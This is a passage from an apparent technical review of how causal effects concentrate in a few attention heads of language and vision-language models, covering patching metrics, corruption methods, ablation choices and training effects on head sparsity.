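The same pattern appears in models that answer questions about images. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) uses pairs of images in which two objects swap places. Both images come with the same question, such as whether one object is to the left or right of the other, so the swap reverses the correct answer. The images are drawings of simple shapes, rendered 3D scenes and photographs.

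Stöhr and colleagues kept only the image pairs for which a model answered correctly on both images, and they balanced the answers so that a head could not score well just by favouring "left". They then patched each head's output from one image's run into the other's, at every token position instead of only the last. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration, as with the recovery scores of Nguyen and colleagues. They averaged the scores over the datasets, separately for left–right, above–below and front–behind.

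In each model, a vision encoder processes the image and a language-model decoder produces the answer. Their heat maps of the decoder heads have many weak cells and a few strong ones, and they also report the range of the scores:

| Model | Decoder heads | Lowest recovery | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | −0.28 | 1.0 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | −0.08 | 0.26 |

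In Gemma, one head was enough to restore the clean behaviour on at least one spatial axis. No single head came close in the other two models. The ranges also show suppressors, the strongest of which in Ministral has an effect three quarters the size of the strongest helpful head's. But a range gives only the highest and lowest scores, so two models could have the same range and very different numbers of heads in between.

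All heads in the vision encoder scored about zero, even though the encoder transmits the positions of the objects. The question is the same in both runs, so the difference between the two images can reach the decoder only through the encoder. The near-zero scores therefore show only that no single head accounts for much of that information.

The strong heads also recur across questions. In Ministral, six heads were in the top ten on all three spatial axes. Three lists of ten heads drawn at random from 832 would almost never share even one. Stöhr and colleagues also found shared heads in the other models, five in Gemma and six in InternVL.

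When the same heads score high on different axes, the ranking stays concentrated after scores are averaged over tasks. If each of the three axes relied on its own ten heads, the average would be spread over 30 heads and look less concentrated than the scores on any one axis.

### Patching several heads at once

Single-head scores don't show whether a few heads together can reproduce the full effect. Testing this requires patching the top $k$ heads in the same run and comparing the result with the effect of patching every head. The smallest $k$ at which the two match is another measure of concentration, one that accounts for how the heads combine.

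Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, reported such a number for GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the prompt continues with "was caring", "she" refers to the nurse, which fits the stereotype. If it continues with "was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. They measured bias by dividing the probability of "was screaming" by the probability of "was caring".

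They also ran each prompt with the pronoun changed, here from "she" to "he". From this second run they took a head's attention weights, which set how much the head draws from each earlier word when it processes the pronoun. They then inserted these weights into the original run, which changed the ratio of the two probabilities. The head's indirect effect is the average proportional change in this ratio.

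Vig and colleagues built sets of heads either by taking those with the strongest individual effects or by using a greedy search, which repeatedly added whichever head increased the joint effect most. Patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads the greedy search chose were all in layers 4 and 5.

Ten heads are about 7% of the heads in this small model, a larger share than the 2% that later became conventional. The figure does not transfer directly to an AIE ranking, because these patches change only which positions a head attends to, while an AIE patch replaces the head's whole output. A head that attended to the same positions in both runs but copied different information from them would have no effect in this experiment but could still have a high AIE.

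The full effect is also a net effect. Vig and colleagues found that most heads contributed little and that many reduced the total. Suppose ten heads add 0.20, some others add 0.10, and the rest subtract 0.10. Patching all of them gives 0.20, the same as patching the ten alone, even though the other heads account for half of the total absolute effect. Ten heads can therefore match the full effect even when the others are active.

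In this experiment, the sum of the single-head effects differed from the joint effect of all heads by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. The single-head scores were therefore a good guide to the heads' combined effect.

As a control, Vig and colleagues repeated the single-head analysis on a GPT-2 small with random weights. They found no similar cluster of strong heads, which makes it unlikely that the method creates such a cluster in any network with this architecture. However, the control is limited because changing the pronoun had a total effect of only 0.07 in the random model, compared with 0.25 in the trained one, so there was much less of an effect to locate.

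In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) patched groups of heads in a much newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model was told either to answer honestly or to lie about whether statements were true or false. They replaced each patched head's output in the honest run with its mean output from lying runs. They then measured how much this changed the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers, relative to the gap before patching. They used 20 instructions to lie, with up to 100 statements for each.

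Most heads had little or no effect on their own, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. Yang and colleagues then patched the top heads together, from one head up to 30, about 3% of the model's 1,024. Patching a handful of them recovered most of the shift from honest answers to lies, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. Yang and colleagues plot the results as a curve but don't state the number of heads at which it levels off.

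The comparison with random heads shows that the result depends on which heads are patched, not just how many. But it is a weak test of whether the tail of low-scoring heads has a large combined effect, because it patches so few of them. A random set of 30 heads would include at least one of the top five only about one time in seven. In the invented ranking with ten strong heads, 30 heads from the tail would have a combined effect of 0.006, less than a third of one top head's effect, even though the whole tail accounts for 30% of the total. Patching every head except the top 30 would be a stronger test.

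A few heads can switch an answer in a working model without being able to produce it alone, because patching them leaves all the other heads running and able to use the patched signal. Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages is a much harder test. When Stöhr and colleagues did this, their models kept more than half of the normal effect only with 71% to 100% of the decoder heads intact.

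The studies differ in how much of this they put into numbers:

| Study | Evidence from single heads | Evidence from patching groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heat map | Count: 10 of 144 heads match the full effect |
| Todd and colleagues | Heat map with the top ten outlined | None; they test summed outputs instead |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Histogram | None; they test summed outputs instead |
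| Xu and colleagues | Heat map with significant heads outlined | None |
| Yanaka and Yamamoto | Heat map | None; they test summed outputs instead |
| Stöhr and colleagues | Heat maps and the range of scores | None; they test groups by removal |
| Yang and colleagues | Heat map | Curve for 1 to 30 heads |

Only Vig and colleagues report how many heads it takes to match the full effect of patching, and their figure is for attention weights in a small model. None of the seven papers gives a top-$k$ share or an effective number for its single-head scores. Both could be computed from the scores behind the heat map or histogram, without running the model again.

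## How the measurement shapes the concentration

Even a precise figure for the top ten heads' share of the total effect would depend on how the researchers measured the scores. Todd and colleagues measured changes in probability, corrupted prompts by shuffling the example answers, patched only the last token, and averaged over 18 tasks. Other choices can change a head's rank or give it a score of zero.

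### Probability or logits

A head's output affects the logits in a roughly linear way, but the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities is not linear at all. If the right answer starts at probability $p$ and a patch adds $\delta$ to its logit, leaving the other logits alone, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ starts at 0.01. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit raises the probability by about 0.006, and a head that adds 4 raises it by about 0.35. The second head adds eight times as much to the logit but gets a score 54 times as high.

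The distortion depends on where the answer starts:

| Starting probability | Gain from +0.5 logits | Gain from +4 logits | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 54 |
| 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.57 | 4.6 |

Measuring effects in probability exaggerates the gap between strong and weak heads when the starting probability is low. When the starting probability is 0.40, it narrows the gap, because probability can't exceed 1 and this limits the stronger head more. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the same two-logit increase can raise probability by one percentage point or by 40, and they warn that probability makes patching plots "overly sharp".

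It is hard to say how much this sharpens GPT-J's ranking, where the top score is about 0.053. If the correct answer started at a probability of 0.01 on every corrupted prompt, the top head would have to add about 1.9 logits to reach that score. A head adding a tenth as much would score 0.002, so a tenfold gap in logits would become a 26-fold gap in scores. If the starting probability were always 0.40, the top head would need to add only 0.22 logits, and a head adding a tenth as much would score almost exactly a tenth as high. GPT-J still answered about two in five queries correctly after the shuffle, so many of its prompts probably start well above 0.01, though some tasks are much easier to guess than others.

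Measuring effects in probability also weights prompts unequally. A small logit increase $\delta$ raises the probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$, so the same increase counts about 25 times as much on a prompt that starts at 0.5 as on one that starts at 0.01. An AIE therefore mostly reflects the prompts where the right answer already had a substantial probability.

The floor at zero probability can also hide heads that hurt the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case of this in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect-object task, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads that lower the right answer's score on this task, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Zhang and Nanda corrupted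 each prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched one head at a time, at all token positions, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

On the corrupted prompts, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the threshold for a harmful head, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, although it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability. Logit difference did detect it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both harmful heads.

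They recommend logit difference for this reason, but it requires a specific wrong answer for comparison and misses anything that raises both answers equally. For example, a head that promotes the names of all capital cities makes "Paris" more likely relative to ordinary words but leaves its lead over "Rome" unchanged. That head could have a high AIE and no effect on the logit difference, even though it does something useful for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a false positive. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They trust logit difference most but advise using several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

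### Noise or replaced words

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the words. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors, and they added it to the second "John". The two methods detected different heads:

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
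|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replaced word | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Each of the four combinations detected between six and eight of the 144 heads, so their rankings look about equally sparse. Together they detected nine different heads, but only four of these were detected by every combination.

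The result for head 0.10 is the clearest error. On ordinary prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred twice, which helps the model choose "Mary". When noise is used to corrupt the prompt and the effect is measured in probability, the head appears to hurt the answer. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise largely destroys this attention pattern, probably because a head in the first layer receives the noisy vector directly.

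Zhang and Nanda also found that noise disrupts later heads that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they give "Mary" 0.26 and the first "John" 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide their attention recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. This evidence, which Zhang and Nanda call tentative, suggests that noise both removes information and puts the model in a state that real text would not produce.

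The disagreement was worse on a task where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When effects were measured by logit difference, word replacement detected five heads and noise detected eight, with three in common. In the noise experiment, head 6.1 counted as harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability.

The choice of word to change matters as much as the method. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and left the second "John" alone, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 scored as helpful by logit difference. Only 9.9 was among the five heads that had scored as helpful under the previous corruption. The model and task were the same, but the new corruption removed the names themselves, so patching identified the heads that copy names.

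When the answers in a list of countries and capitals are shuffled, the list still shows that the answers are capitals. A head that signals only the kind of answer therefore has much the same output on clean and shuffled prompts, so patching it changes little and its AIE is near zero. Yanaka and Yamamoto used prompts that contain no examples, and on those the same head could score high.

The detection rule also deserves some suspicion. At most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations from the mean, so only a minority of heads can ever meet the threshold. The threshold also depends on the strongest head's effect. If one head in a 144-head model has an effect of 0.50, ten have 0.05 and the rest have none, the threshold is about 0.09 and only the strongest head meets it. If that head had no effect, the threshold would fall to about 0.03, and the other ten would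 meet it with their effects unchanged.

### Activations the model would not produce

Replacing words avoids the noise problem in the corrupted run, but the patch can still put the model in an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention shift a model's internal activations away from their normal range. The shift is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore its direction. It is a problem when it activates a part of the network that stays inactive on real inputs.

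They give a small example with three hidden units, each active only when its input is positive. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, class B inputs activate none, and the network reports class A whenever any unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input should make it resemble class A, and the network does then report class A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the addition activates only the third unit, which no real input of either class activates, so the output changes through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use to recognise class A.

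An AIE patch could cause a similar error. It inserts a head's average output into a run where all the other heads carry information from shuffled examples. That average may not match the head's output on any single prompt, and the model may never produce the combination by itself. Grant and colleagues did not test head-by-head patching, so it is unknown how often this inflates an AIE. They advise researchers to report how far a patch moves the activations and to test the patch in several contexts.

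### Patching only the last token

Because an AIE patch changes only the last token, a head that does its work on the examples gets no credit for it.

Zhang and Nanda's results for another task show how much this can matter. They studied a four-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next parameter. They replaced that name where it first occurs, then patched every head separately at each token position. Using logit difference, they detected seven heads. Four, all in the later layers, mattered at the last token. The other three, all in the first layer, mattered where the name first occurs, so patching only the last token would have missed them.

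Larger models also do part of the computation at earlier tokens when they learn from examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies three models, each with three to four billion parameters, as they label sentences with invented words. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new sentence to label. About twenty heads in the middle layers add each example sentence's class to the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the last token, about ninety heads in later layers match the new sentence's class against these stored classes and copy the matching labels. Patching a middle-layer head at the last token does not change what it stored at the earlier labels.

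Patching at the labels might not make these heads stand out either. None of them carried more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence's class, though the top twenty together carried 64% to 92%. In Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, the two groups make up nearly a tenth of the 1,152 heads, far more than the usual 2%.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) provides evidence that earlier tokens matter in Gemma-2 2B on tasks like naming capitals. It compares two kinds of circuits (sets of connections between positions). In the simpler kind, information only passes from the examples to the end of the prompt. In the fuller kind, the examples also influence one another. With ten examples, the fuller circuits explained at least 90% of the model's performance, far more than the simpler ones on some tasks.

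In Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows a similar pattern on sums with clock times. After ablation (removing the head's contribution), restoring this head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it on the answer repaired 6%. The prompt includes its own last token, so some of the 82% could have come from restoring the output at that token.

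Adding up scores across all positions creates other problems. Positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the connections between components of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, once with this cancellation and once with absolute scores. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method on different samples. Small effects at many positions can also outweigh one large effect at a single position. Scoring each position separately avoids both problems. It also shows when one head does two jobs, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes of a head in the Python model.

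### Averaging over tasks

Averaging divides a specialist head's effect by the number of tasks. A head that adds 0.30 to the right answer's probability on one task of 40, and nothing on the others, has an AIE of 0.0075, the same as a head that adds 0.0075 on every task. The AIE therefore doesn't distinguish a head that may be crucial to one task from a head that could be removed with little effect on any single task.

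Averaging across tasks can make a model seem to rely on the same few heads for everything. In a hypothetical model, ten heads each have an indirect effect of 0.03 on all 40 tasks, and each task also has five other heads that each have an effect of 0.06 on that task alone.

| | One task | Average over 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General heads | 10 at 0.03 | 10 at 0.03 |
| Specialists with an effect | 5 at 0.06 | 200 at 0.0015 |
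| Top-ten share | 75% | 50% |
| Effective number of heads | 13 | 38 |

The five strongest heads on each task are specialists. None of them ranks in the top ten when effects are averaged across tasks, and on a heat map they would be a twentieth as dark as the general heads. The top-ten share and the effective number would correctly show that the average is less concentrated than any single task.

A head that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can also have an AIE of zero, for example if it adds 0.05 on half of the tasks and subtracts 0.05 on the rest. In Pythia-410M, Wang found a group of heads that suppressed the right answer on one of the number-labelling tasks but supported it on antonyms.

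Todd and colleagues also broke the effects down by task, which showed that the averaged ranking in GPT-J partly reflects heads that are shared across tasks. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) requires such sharing by computing a separate AIE for each task and keeping only the heads that score high consistently. This rules out heads that rank high because of one very large effect, but by design it also excludes heads that specialize in particular tasks.

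### Zero or average as the reference

A patching score compares two outputs of the same head, so it depends on which output is used as the second. In an AIE, the second is the head's output on the shuffled prompt. Many other rankings come from ablation, where researchers remove a head from a working model by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts.

Zero ablation and mean ablation measure different things. A head's output on prompt $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the prompt. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

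Suppose head A adds the same vector on every prompt, and later layers need that vector to work properly. Setting its output to zero (zero ablation) lowers the right answer's lead by 2 logits, but replacing its output with the average (mean ablation) changes nothing. Head B adds 1 logit to the lead of whichever answer is right, and its contributions average out to zero. Ablating head B either way lowers the lead by 1 logit, so zero ablation ranks head A first and mean ablation ranks head B first. Head A would also have an AIE of zero, because its output is the same on clean and shuffled prompts.

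Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several kinds of ablation with a more targeted one on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The targeted version replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt containing other names. Across attention heads and MLPs, its rank correlation was 0.59 with zero ablation and 0.83 with mean ablation.

They also searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the average. No constant contains information about the prompt, so the extra damage from zero or the average must come from inserting an unsuitable value. Zero ablation can therefore make many components look important when the model barely needs the information they carry, which would make a ranking look less concentrated.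 Similarly, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more components to maintain good performance when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

The choice of reference value can reverse the apparent effect of a group of heads. When Wang set the heads that support the right answer to zero, accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and rule family. Replacing them with their task averages lowered accuracy for one rule family but raised it for the other. The average lead of the right answer fell either way, so the reversal also depends on using accuracy as the measure.

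Rankings based on the size of a head's output have the same problem. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by their average output on a task, with and without subtracting their average output on general text. The two top-ten lists share only five or six heads. Without the subtraction, heads whose outputs are large on any text rank higher, and a function vector built from these heads was useless on the "capital" task.

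### Checks on a sparse ranking

A researcher who finds a few high-scoring heads can test how far each choice is responsible:

- **Metric:** compute the top-ten share and effective number from log-probabilities as well as probabilities, and from logit differences if the task has a natural wrong answer. The same patched runs supply all of these.
- **Corruption:** repeat the ranking with another kind of uninformative prompt, such as one with no examples or with examples of a different task.
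- **Position:** patch each head at the example answers as well as at the last token, and keep the scores separate.
- **Averaging:** report the concentration within each task before averaging over tasks.
- **Inserted value:** replace the average output with outputs from single clean prompts, and measure how far each patch moves the later activations from their normal range.

A further control is to repeat the procedure with average outputs from other shuffled prompts. These prompts have the same layout and vocabulary, but their averages contain little about the task, so no head should score high. If the usual top heads still do, part of their score comes from inserting any average, rather than from the task information in it.

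The number of strong heads and their identity need separate tests. In Zhang and Nanda's indirect-object experiments, changing the method hardly changed the number of strong heads but did change which heads were strong, although their detection rule helped keep the number low. If the effective number stays small across all these versions of the measurement on fresh prompts, the concentration is unlikely to be due to any one choice. If it rises sharply after switching to logits or scoring earlier tokens, the original metric or choice of tokens missed some heads.

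## How architecture and training concentrate the effect

If a ranking stays concentrated under all of these checks, the cause must be in the model. How a transformer moves information and how it learns could both favour a few heads.

### Attention as the route from the examples

An MLP processes each token position separately, so only attention heads can move information from one position to another. Todd and colleagues scored only heads for this reason. The last token of their prompts is the same for every task, so any information at that position about whether the task is antonyms or capitals must have arrived through heads.

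This explains why some heads must matter, but not why only a few do. Every head could carry a small part of the signal, in which case no single patch would have much effect. The highest AIE is about 0.053 in GPT-J, which has 448 heads, and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, which has 5,120. If each head's effect shrank in proportion to the number of heads, the top score in Llama 2 70B would be about 0.005. The two models differ in much more than their number of heads, but such a large gap between the expected and actual scores is hard to reconcile with an even spread.

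While GPT-J processes the last token, its top ten heads give most of their attention to the example answers, such as "cold" and "small" in a list of antonyms. Todd and colleagues show this pattern for six tasks, which suggests one reason why the same heads score high on many tasks. A head that attends to the answers in a list can do so whether they are antonyms or capitals, and pass on whatever earlier layers have stored there. However, Todd and colleagues plotted the pattern only for the top ten heads, so many low-scoring heads might attend to the answers too.

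*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* examines how such heads combine the examples, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. It defines a function vector for a single prompt, as the sum of the last-token outputs of the function-vector (FV) heads, the heads with the highest AIE. To isolate the contribution of example $i$, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then approximated the vector from the full prompt as a weighted sum:

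$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

Each position in the prompt has one weight, shared across a batch of prompts. The approximation's average cosine similarity to the real vector was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction), and it explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Adding the approximate vector to a prompt without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the real one gave.

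Some of this additivity is built into attention, because a head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from each position. On ordinary prompts the weights mostly reflect position, with later examples counting more, although the architecture would allow them to vary much more from prompt to prompt.

Content matters more when some examples are ambiguous. An already capitalised word paired with itself, for example, fits both a capitalisation task and a copying task. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the FV heads attended more to the clear examples. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones.

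Letting the examples influence one another strengthened the preference. The researchers measured the spread of attention with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all examples get equal attention and 0 when one example gets all of it. On ambiguous prompts, interaction between the examples lowered the entropy by 0.08 to 0.15 on average. For comparison, going from equal attention over three examples to a 60%, 20% and 20% split lowers it by about 0.14.

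A head that pools evidence in this way can handle a prompt with three examples or ten, so a longer prompt doesn't require more heads. However, the experiments covered only heads already selected for their causal effect, so they show how those heads work but don't explain why the model has so few of them.

### Models with a second route

Some language models use state-space layers, such as those in the Mamba family, which carry a running summary forward from token to token instead of attending to earlier positions. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, computed AIEs for transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They treated each head or block in a state-space layer as an attention head.

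In both hybrids, the top-ranked heads were mainly attention heads. This is weak evidence in Hymba, where 800 of the 832 scored units are attention heads. Zamba2 is a better test because it has 2,368 state-space heads and only 192 attention heads (7.5% of the total), yet attention heads still dominated the top of the ranking. Training therefore seems to favour attention heads for carrying the task even when state-space heads are available.

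Adding the outputs of the top-ranked blocks to prompts without examples improved performance even in a pure Mamba model, which has no attention. The same procedure barely helped its successor, Mamba2, which divides each layer into many narrow heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow head may be unable to hold much information about a task.

Yin and Steinhardt found a similar hint in transformers. Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters had markedly higher top scores than the other models in their study. These two Pythia models have heads with 256 and 128 dimensions, respectively, while other models of about that size have heads with 64 to 80. A wider head could carry more of the signal by itself, which would concentrate the effect. But the 1-billion-parameter model also has only 128 heads, so each one is a larger part of the model. Llama 2 7B, whose heads also have 128 dimensions,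 had low scores. Yin and Steinhardt call the evidence preliminary.

### Induction heads that become FV heads

Architecture alone can't produce the strong heads, since Vig and colleagues found no similar cluster in a GPT-2 with random weights. To study how these heads form, Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in seven Pythia models at eight points during training.

Researchers compared FV heads with induction heads, which earlier work had treated as the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely.

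To measure this behaviour, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens, $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, followed by the same sequence again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. Random tokens prevent the model from relying on which words usually go together. A head's induction score adds up the attention it gives to the token that came next the first time:

$$\text{induction score} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_{50}.$$

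Here $\alpha_i$ is the head's attention weight on $r_{i+1}$ while the model processes $r'_i$. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 sequences and divided it by the head's total attention, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Unlike an AIE, the score measures only where a head attends, so a head could have a perfect induction score and no effect on the output.

In fully trained models, induction heads and FV heads are mostly different heads. The top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by AIE had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and shared 5% to 15% in the others. The scores are still related, since the FV heads in most models ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Todd and colleagues found the same partial overlap in GPT-J, using a nearly identical measure. Three of its top ten heads by AIE scored 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31 for induction. Several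 of the others attended to the example answers in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, or 11% of the way, and kept strengthening until the end. Accuracy on few-shot tasks began to rise at about the same time as the induction scores and kept improving.

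Yin and Steinhardt then tracked individual heads during training. Many that finished as strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their AIEs rose. No head made the opposite change, since the final induction heads had low AIEs throughout.

The timing makes this asymmetry less surprising. At step 1,000 there were no FV heads to turn into induction heads, and by the time FV heads appeared, induction scores had stopped rising. A brief change in either direction could also have gone undetected between the eight checkpoints.

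Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some heads change. One is that a model first learns induction, a simple mechanism, then replaces it in some heads with one that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the order of events, but some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head could then still do induction, but its induction score would fall because it divides its attention between more jobs. Yin and Steinhardt consider this harder to reconcile with their finding that removing FV heads with low induction scores still damages few-shot performance. That result is evidence against the idea that FV heads need induction to be useful, but some heads could still do both jobs. For future work, they propose removing induction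 heads during training to see whether FV heads still form, which would be a more direct test.

The checkpoints show that the top heads become stronger, but not necessarily that the effect becomes more concentrated. Yin and Steinhardt plot the average score of the top 2% of heads. If every head's score doubled between two checkpoints, that average would double too, but the top heads' share of the total would not change.

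### Training for sparser attention

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for using few heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rewarding sparse attention. They further trained existing models to use as few attention edges as possible, where an edge is a link from one token to another within a head.

Each possible edge gets a gate that is either open or closed. The match between the two tokens' query and key sets the probability that the gate is open. Writing $A_l$ for the gates in layer $l$, training solves

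$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and CE is its usual prediction loss. The limit $\tau$ on this loss stops the model from using fewer edges if that would make its predictions much worse. The training procedure puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the limit and less when it is above.

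| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues then counted how many heads each model needed for a task. They ranked the heads by how much patching in a corrupted activation changed the logit difference, rather than by AIE. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked heads that preserved 90% of the logit difference when they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with zero or an average.

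On a prompt where GPT-2 had to finish copying a string of letters, the original model needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse model needed nine. On the other tasks, including the indirect-object and Python documentation tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the originals. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ greatly in how many heads they need, so neither the task nor the number of heads determines how concentrated the effect is. The penalty applied only to edges, and the number of heads needed fell as a result.

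The comparison is limited because Draye and colleagues compared the sparse models with the originals, not with models that had the same extra training without the penalty. Some heads may also have become unnecessary only because nearly all their gates were closed. But the result for the original GPT-2 is informative even without the comparison, since the model needed 61 heads, or 42% of its total, for the simple task of copying a letter when the rest could not help.

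Changes outside attention can also concentrate the effect. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer, four-head transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. They varied the feed-forward network and measured how much each head contributed directly to the logit of the correct digit. For the tens and hundreds digits, where the model may have to carry a 1, the strongest head in the standard model supplied about 29% of the heads' total contribution, compared with 25% under an even split.

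Cutting the feed-forward network from 256 hidden units to 64 raised the strongest head's share to 57%. The share rose to 63% in a mixture-of-experts model, which has four small feed-forward networks and sends each token through only one. If the other three heads divide the rest equally, the effective number of heads falls from 4.0 in the standard model to 2.3 in the mixture of experts.

All these models solved the task perfectly. The strongest head's share was just as high when a fixed random rule assigned tokens to the small networks, so the concentration did not depend on learning which network to use. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that attention takes over computation when each token has less feed-forward capacity. The result is well controlled, with five random starting points for each design, but they do not claim that the effect would be as large in large language models. For the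 final carry into a fourth digit, one head already dominated in the standard model, and changing the design made little difference.

### Tasks and models with a more even spread

How concentrated the ranking is can depend on the task, even within the same model. Wang and colleagues computed separate AIEs for tasks that require recalling stored knowledge, such as a capital or a currency, and tasks that require understanding a passage, such as judging whether a post is hate speech or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The high scores were concentrated in a few heads on the recall tasks but much less so on the comprehension tasks, and in most of the models the two groups shared few top heads.

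Part of this difference may come from the measurement. Many of the comprehension tasks have only two or three possible answers, so shuffling the examples leaves a large share of them correct by chance. A patch then has less to restore, and random error makes up more of each score, so the ranking looks more even. Wang and colleagues also compare heat maps by eye and report no measure of concentration. Still, a broader spread on such tasks is plausible, because Gao and Gao used a different method and traced sentence labelling in Qwen3-4B to nearly a tenth of its heads.

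Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, provide a case where the head may be the wrong unit. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, analysed ViT-B, an image classifier with twelve heads per layer. They estimated each dimension's contribution to the output by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real image, then added up the contributions within each head. They summarised the twelve totals with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all are equal in size and 1 when only one is not zero. For $n$ heads it can be written in terms of the effective number:

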